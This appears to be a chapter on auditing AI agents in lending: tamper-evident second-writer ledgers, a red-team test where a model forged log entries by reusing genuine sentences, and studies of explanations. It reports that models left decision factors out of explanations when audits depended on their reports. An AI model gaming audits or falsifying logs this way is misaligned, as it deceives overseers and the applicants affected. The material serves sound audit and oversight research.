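The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which answers rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share of answers they marked this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a language model to read logs should check where its quotations come from instead of relying on the model's rating of its own evidence.

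### Adding a second writer

An auditor can check a harness's log against a second record kept by software the harness doesn't control. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded events at both points. Their record, which they called the ledger, contained every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. An event that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's log, and an entry that appears only in the log was invented or altered. The comparison follows fixed rules, so nobody has to judge whether a passage looks suspicious.

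A November 2026 test of the comparison used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 and rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and it correctly identified tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped from 15 of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or somewhat higher because the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks.

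An earlier test shows what might happen when a lender first sets up such a system. On 115 records from a different model, the comparison found 109 alterations but also wrongly flagged 37 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had a harmless cause, such as a final tool result that the harness saved but had no reason to send to the model. After the researchers wrote exemptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. A lender with its own log format would probably have to find the harmless causes and write exemptions for them too. An auditor should read these exemptions because the comparison doesn't check what they cover.

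The researchers then tried to defeat the system. They gave a language model the rules and the ledger and had it add a false passage to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence in the wrong place succeeded. Halfway through, the researchers made a one-line correction, which caught all 50 attempts in the second half. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rule had raised none.

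A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false result. The ledger's list of processes still exposed the change in all 11 cases because it included the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. A lender that recorded only the messages to and from the model would have missed all 11 changes.

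### What a second writer costs and cannot see

The computing overhead is low. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, though the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept duplicates of some files. Passing each call through the extra software typically added about a millisecond.

Keeping the second writer separate takes more work. The harness must have no other route to the model or the internet, and it must not be able to write to the ledger as the second writer. Each log format also needs its own comparison rules, which took 15 to 26 lines of code.

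For a lender, the ledger would also hold a second copy of applicants' personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content of each entry and makes it unreadable after a set period, but keeps the hashes so that the chain can still be verified. After that period, an auditor could confirm that an entry existed and what the system decided, but couldn't compare the entry's text with the harness's record.

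The second writer misses events that don't pass through the points where it records. For example, the result of an agent's last tool call may never go back to the model, in which case the ledger has only the exit code. One of the two alterations missed in November changed a final test result from "failed" to "passed". The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, because no other party can confirm what they should contain.

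The ledger also cannot establish that its contents are true. It can show that the credit bureau's system returned a car loan, but the applicant may no longer have owed the money. It can show that the model wrote "high ratio of debt to income", but the ratio may not have led to the refusal.

The second writer also has to be independent of whoever might want to change the record. If the lender runs both the harness and the ledger, it can rewrite both. The model's provider may hold copies of the calls that the lender can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the November runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so they couldn't check the rest against an outside copy.

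All of these tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A lending agent would run in a different setting, where outside parties may already keep their own records of its actions. A credit bureau can record each request for a file, and an email provider can record each message sent. If the agent's log shows that it fetched a credit file on 4 March and the bureau has no request from the lender that day, the auditor has a contradiction to investigate. A matching request would confirm that the lender asked for the file, but the auditor would still need the messages sent to the model to find out whether the agent received the debts listed in the file.

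## How an auditor tests a summary

The auditor must know which claim the credit bureau's record of 4 March would settle before asking for it. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if somebody has fixed its policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance and the auditor can obtain the records. If these terms aren't fixed first, an auditor who starts with the file can end up testing whatever claim it happens to prove.

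*ISAE 3000 Revised*, the IAASB's international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, requires practitioners to establish before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and that they can expect to obtain the evidence. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results with them. Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "our lending is responsible", are not suitable.

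If the preconditions for an engagement are not met and nobody can fix this, the auditor must normally turn it down. The standard allows an engagement on one aspect of a subject, so a narrower one may still be possible. For example, an auditor could agree to test the outcome and inputs in a loan summary but not its confidence figure, as long as the report makes this clear.

### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in a period met a policy, Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts:

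- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records show that nothing in scope went uncaptured and that every action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Even a well-specified claim can turn out undecidable, for example if a storage fault has destroyed a log it depends on.

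### Why a gap blocks support but not contradiction

Suppose a firm claims that its AI agent had permission for every email it sent. In one history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In another, it also sent *c* without permission and left *c* out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log reads the same two entries either way, so any rule based on that log must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives either verdict wrongly, can only return "undecidable" here.

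The argument holds however unlikely the second history is. That makes it stricter than ordinary assurance work, where practitioners accept a small risk of error and evidence is usually, in the IAASB's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor could reasonably decide that a hidden email is improbable, but would be relying on a judgement about the firm rather than on the log.

One exception is enough to contradict the claim. If a mail gateway run by another team shows that the agent sent *c*, and the complete list of permissions has none for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every unrecorded violation. The auditor could do this with a log written by a system that every email must pass through and that the agent doesn't control, but signing the agent's own log would not be enough.

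Likewise, if only the firm's own software recorded that a person approved the recipient and the attachment, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved either.

The proofs assume that independent records are accurate and that the firm may leave out actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues made a harness invent entries, so the second assumption can fail, though a firm seldom has a reason to invent a breach of its own policy. Errors in the independent records are a bigger worry, because a single false exception would contradict a true claim. An auditor should check an exception carefully before relying on it.

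### One email claim and five sets of records

Zhao and colleagues invent a case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. They turn this statement into a claim an auditor can test, which is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve, before the email is sent, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

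The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records permissions, and the mail gateway records deliveries. The verdict depends on what the auditor has:

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable | A configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
| Email 19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came first | This email met the policy | The other March emails still need checking |
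| Email 23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no permission in a complete server log | March claim contradicted | The confirmation was not an authorisation |
| Email 31: no permission named, and the server's log for that hour lost | This email undecidable | The lost log may have held the permission |
| A valid signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have used the same account |

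The user may well have wanted to send email 23, but the verdict concerns only policy P-7, which required a permission from the server. Under a draft internet standard on identity for AI agents, confirmations in an agent's interface likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization". If the firm rewrote P-7 to accept such confirmations, email 23 would no longer contradict the claim. But the auditor still couldn't support the claim, because the only evidence of the approval would come from the agent's own software.

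The auditor should not report a violation for email 31, because permission may have existed even though the surviving records don't show it. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure. For the fourth email, the firm could set up the gateway to record which program sent each message.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take.

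### The loan summary, field by field

The loan summary describes one decision, so an auditor can support most of its entries without accounting for a whole month of actions. The table applies the method to the refusal of 4 March, using the invented details from earlier: a credit file dated 2 December, a disputed car loan and nine months of credit history. It also adds a letter from the car lender confirming that the applicant repaid the loan on 15 January.

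| Field | Claim to test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The lender refused the loan and told the applicant | Loan system and the applicant's copy of the letter | Supported |
| Inputs | The model received the file that the bureau sent | The bureau's copy | Supported |
| Inputs | The debts in the file were correct on 4 March | The car lender's letter | Contradicted |
| Inputs | The recorded model version gives 0.31 on these inputs | Rerun | Supported |
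| Inputs | The policy in force set the cut-off at 0.25 | Dated policy and its approval | Supported |
| Reasons | The debt ratio made the difference between approval and refusal | Counterfactual test | Supported |
| Confidence | Reviewers would uphold 90% of refusals like this one | Sample of similar refusals | Undecidable for now |
| Confidence | The applicant would have defaulted | None available | Undecidable |
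| Limitations | The lender knew of no gap specific to this case | Its request for a new file on 3 March | Contradicted |
| Human review | An officer with authority approved the refusal | Case system and staff register | Supported |
| Human review | The officer weighed the evidence | Screen records, which can only contradict it | Undecidable |

The inputs need several rows because an auditor can find evidence that supports one claim about a credit file and contradicts another. The bureau sent the file and the model received it, but one of the debts it listed no longer existed by 4 March.

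A rerun that returns 0.31 confirms the score but doesn't rule out an earlier run. If someone at the lender scored the application twice, got 0.22 the first time and saved only the second result, the rerun would still match. To check that the lender scored the application only once, the auditor would need a record the lender doesn't write, such as the vendor's count of model calls.

To run a counterfactual test of the stated reason, the auditor reruns the decision without the car loan, which returns 0.23. The stated reason is therefore true, but the ratio was too high only because it included a debt the applicant had already repaid. An auditor who tested the reason without checking the inputs would have missed that the decision was wrong.

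The auditor must decide what counts as a reason in this test before seeing any results. Suppose a longer credit history would lower the risk score from 0.31 to 0.28 without changing the decision. The summary was right to omit credit history if a reason counts only when changing it reverses the decision, but the summary is incomplete if anything that noticeably raises the score counts. An auditor who chose between these rules after seeing the results could report either conclusion. If a language model had made the decision, the rule would also have to specify how many times to run the model, how large a change counts, and an irrelevant edit to use as a control.

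The auditor also needs to test factors that the summary doesn't name. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared audits that depend on what a model reports with audits that don't, using five language models and four datasets. When the chance of an audit depended on the report, the models more often gave zero weight to factors that had affected the decision. Audits that didn't depend on the report produced less distortion. An auditor could therefore choose some of the factors to test at random, without telling the lender which ones. ISAE 3000 also warns that discussing detailed procedures with the organisation can make those procedures too predictable. The lender can know the decision rule in advance without knowing which inputs the auditor will change.

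The sample of 400 refusals behind the fuller confidence entry included only applicants with at least twelve months of credit history, and this applicant had nine months. The 90% figure may therefore be accurate for the applicants it covers without being evidence about this refusal. The lender could find out whether the figure also holds for applicants with shorter histories by having reviewers check a sample of their refusals.

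The limitations field lists no gap specific to this case, which implies that the lender knew of none. The request for a new credit file is enough on its own to contradict that. Without the request, the auditor could have supported the narrower claim that the lender ran certain checks and found nothing.

The officer's click resembles the chat confirmation for email 23. For the click to count as an authorisation under the credit policy, it needs a matching entry in a register of who may refuse loans, preferably one that another department keeps. The approval should also be tied to the application, the score and the proposed outcome, so that nobody can change the figures afterwards and keep the approval.

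### How a written reason affects the person checking it

An auditor who reads a fluent rationale before testing it may become less likely to find the error. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group got a different kind of explanation:

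| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that one-sided explanations and chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but the chain of thought did not change how often people accepted wrong answers and helped them recognise right ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%.

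The group given arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. The approach is still worth trying because a lender can cheaply ask a model for the case against its own decision.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not detectably differ between the groups. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase with explanations came from cases in which the model was wrong.

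The effect may be worse when the advice is to refuse. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on real proposals for new ventures and projects. Evaluators who got AI recommendations did better than those without AI. Adding written reasons made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from a later version of the study that the reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

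*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It found that explanations improved appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice will raise this score whenever the advice is usually right.

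People may also read the explanation instead of checking the decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew users' attention but did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's suggestions. The study concludes that users treated the explanations as reassurance rather than as evidence to evaluate.

A coherent explanation can accompany a worse decision. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave a language-model agent simulated payments that were hard for a scoring model to classify. The agent could look up transaction details, the model's score and similar past cases. It was right on 65.0% of a balanced sample, compared with 71.7% for the scoring model alone. In most cases where the two disagreed, the agent replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale every time.

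None of these experiments tested professional auditors, who may be more sceptical. It is sensible for the auditor to read the inputs and the policy first, write down the expected outcome and the tests to run, and only then open the rationale field. This takes some time on each file. Where reasons are long, links to the supporting documents probably help more than better prose, since the law students in the debt-case trial did well with an assistant that quoted the file.

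How checkers are paid can also affect which explanations they examine. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), people acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might show that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. A lender should therefore not let staff whose bonuses depend on loan results decide which explanations to examine.

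### Getting the evidence, and what it costs

The lender must answer for the refusal, but other companies may hold much of the evidence. Piernot and Jankov (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. The lender's contract with its vendor should therefore cover these details as well as the logs. The lender would pay for the integration and perhaps a higher fee, and it might have fewer vendors to choose from. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract. It could still record everything that passes between its systems and the vendor's, though this would not show what happened inside the vendor's system.

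A vendor that treats its model as a trade secret may let the auditor only submit test applications. An independent expert could then inspect the model at the vendor's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and confirm that its hash matches the one in the decision record. Somebody has to pay the expert, and readers of the audit report have to trust findings they can't check. If the vendor allows only a few tests, the auditor won't be able to settle some claims about reasons. ISAE 3000 normally requires a practitioner to refuse an assurance job if the client proposes restrictions that would make it impossible to reach a conclusion.

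Retention is cheaper to fix. The lender deletes its logs after six months, but it could keep decision records for as long as it expects challenges and suspend deletion when a complaint arrives. At Solozobov's upper estimate of 20 KB for a full record, 100,000 decisions a year for seven years would take up 14 GB. Credit files and letters would add to this, but storage is unlikely to be the main expense. The bigger drawback is the risk of holding so much personal data, which the lender has to protect for years.

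The lender will have to delete some of that data. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep data that identifies people only as long as they need it for their purposes, though they can refuse to erase what they need for legal claims. The lender could limit the loss by testing a random sample of decisions soon after making them, saving the results without names, and then deleting the letters and credit files on schedule. A log giving the date of each deletion and the rule that required it would let an auditor tell a planned deletion from a suspicious gap. But the saved results would cover only what the testers chose to check, and unless an outsider ran the tests, the auditor would have to rely on the lender's own work. Removing names also may not make the data anonymous, because an unusual combination of income, debts and postcode can identify a person.

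Auditors usually have to rely on samples because testing every decision thoroughly would be expensive. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no violations, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 refusals and still finding no violations. At 20 minutes per file, the smaller sample would take 100 hours and the larger one 1,000.

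The model calls may cost less than people's time. Testing four versions of the applicant's letter took 120 calls, so testing 300 letters the same way would take 36,000, or $360 at an assumed price of one cent per call. Someone would still have to choose the edits for each letter and read the results.

A sample can contradict the claim that every refusal followed the policy but can't support that claim, because a violation may be in a file that nobody opened. Zhao and colleagues leave sampling out of their method. A lender that relies on samples should claim only what the samples can support, such as "at least 99% of refusals in March followed version 3 of the credit policy", and state the confidence level. It should reserve "every" for checks that software can run on all the refusals, such as comparing each score with the cut-off. Even then, it would need an independent count of applications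 to show that none were missing.
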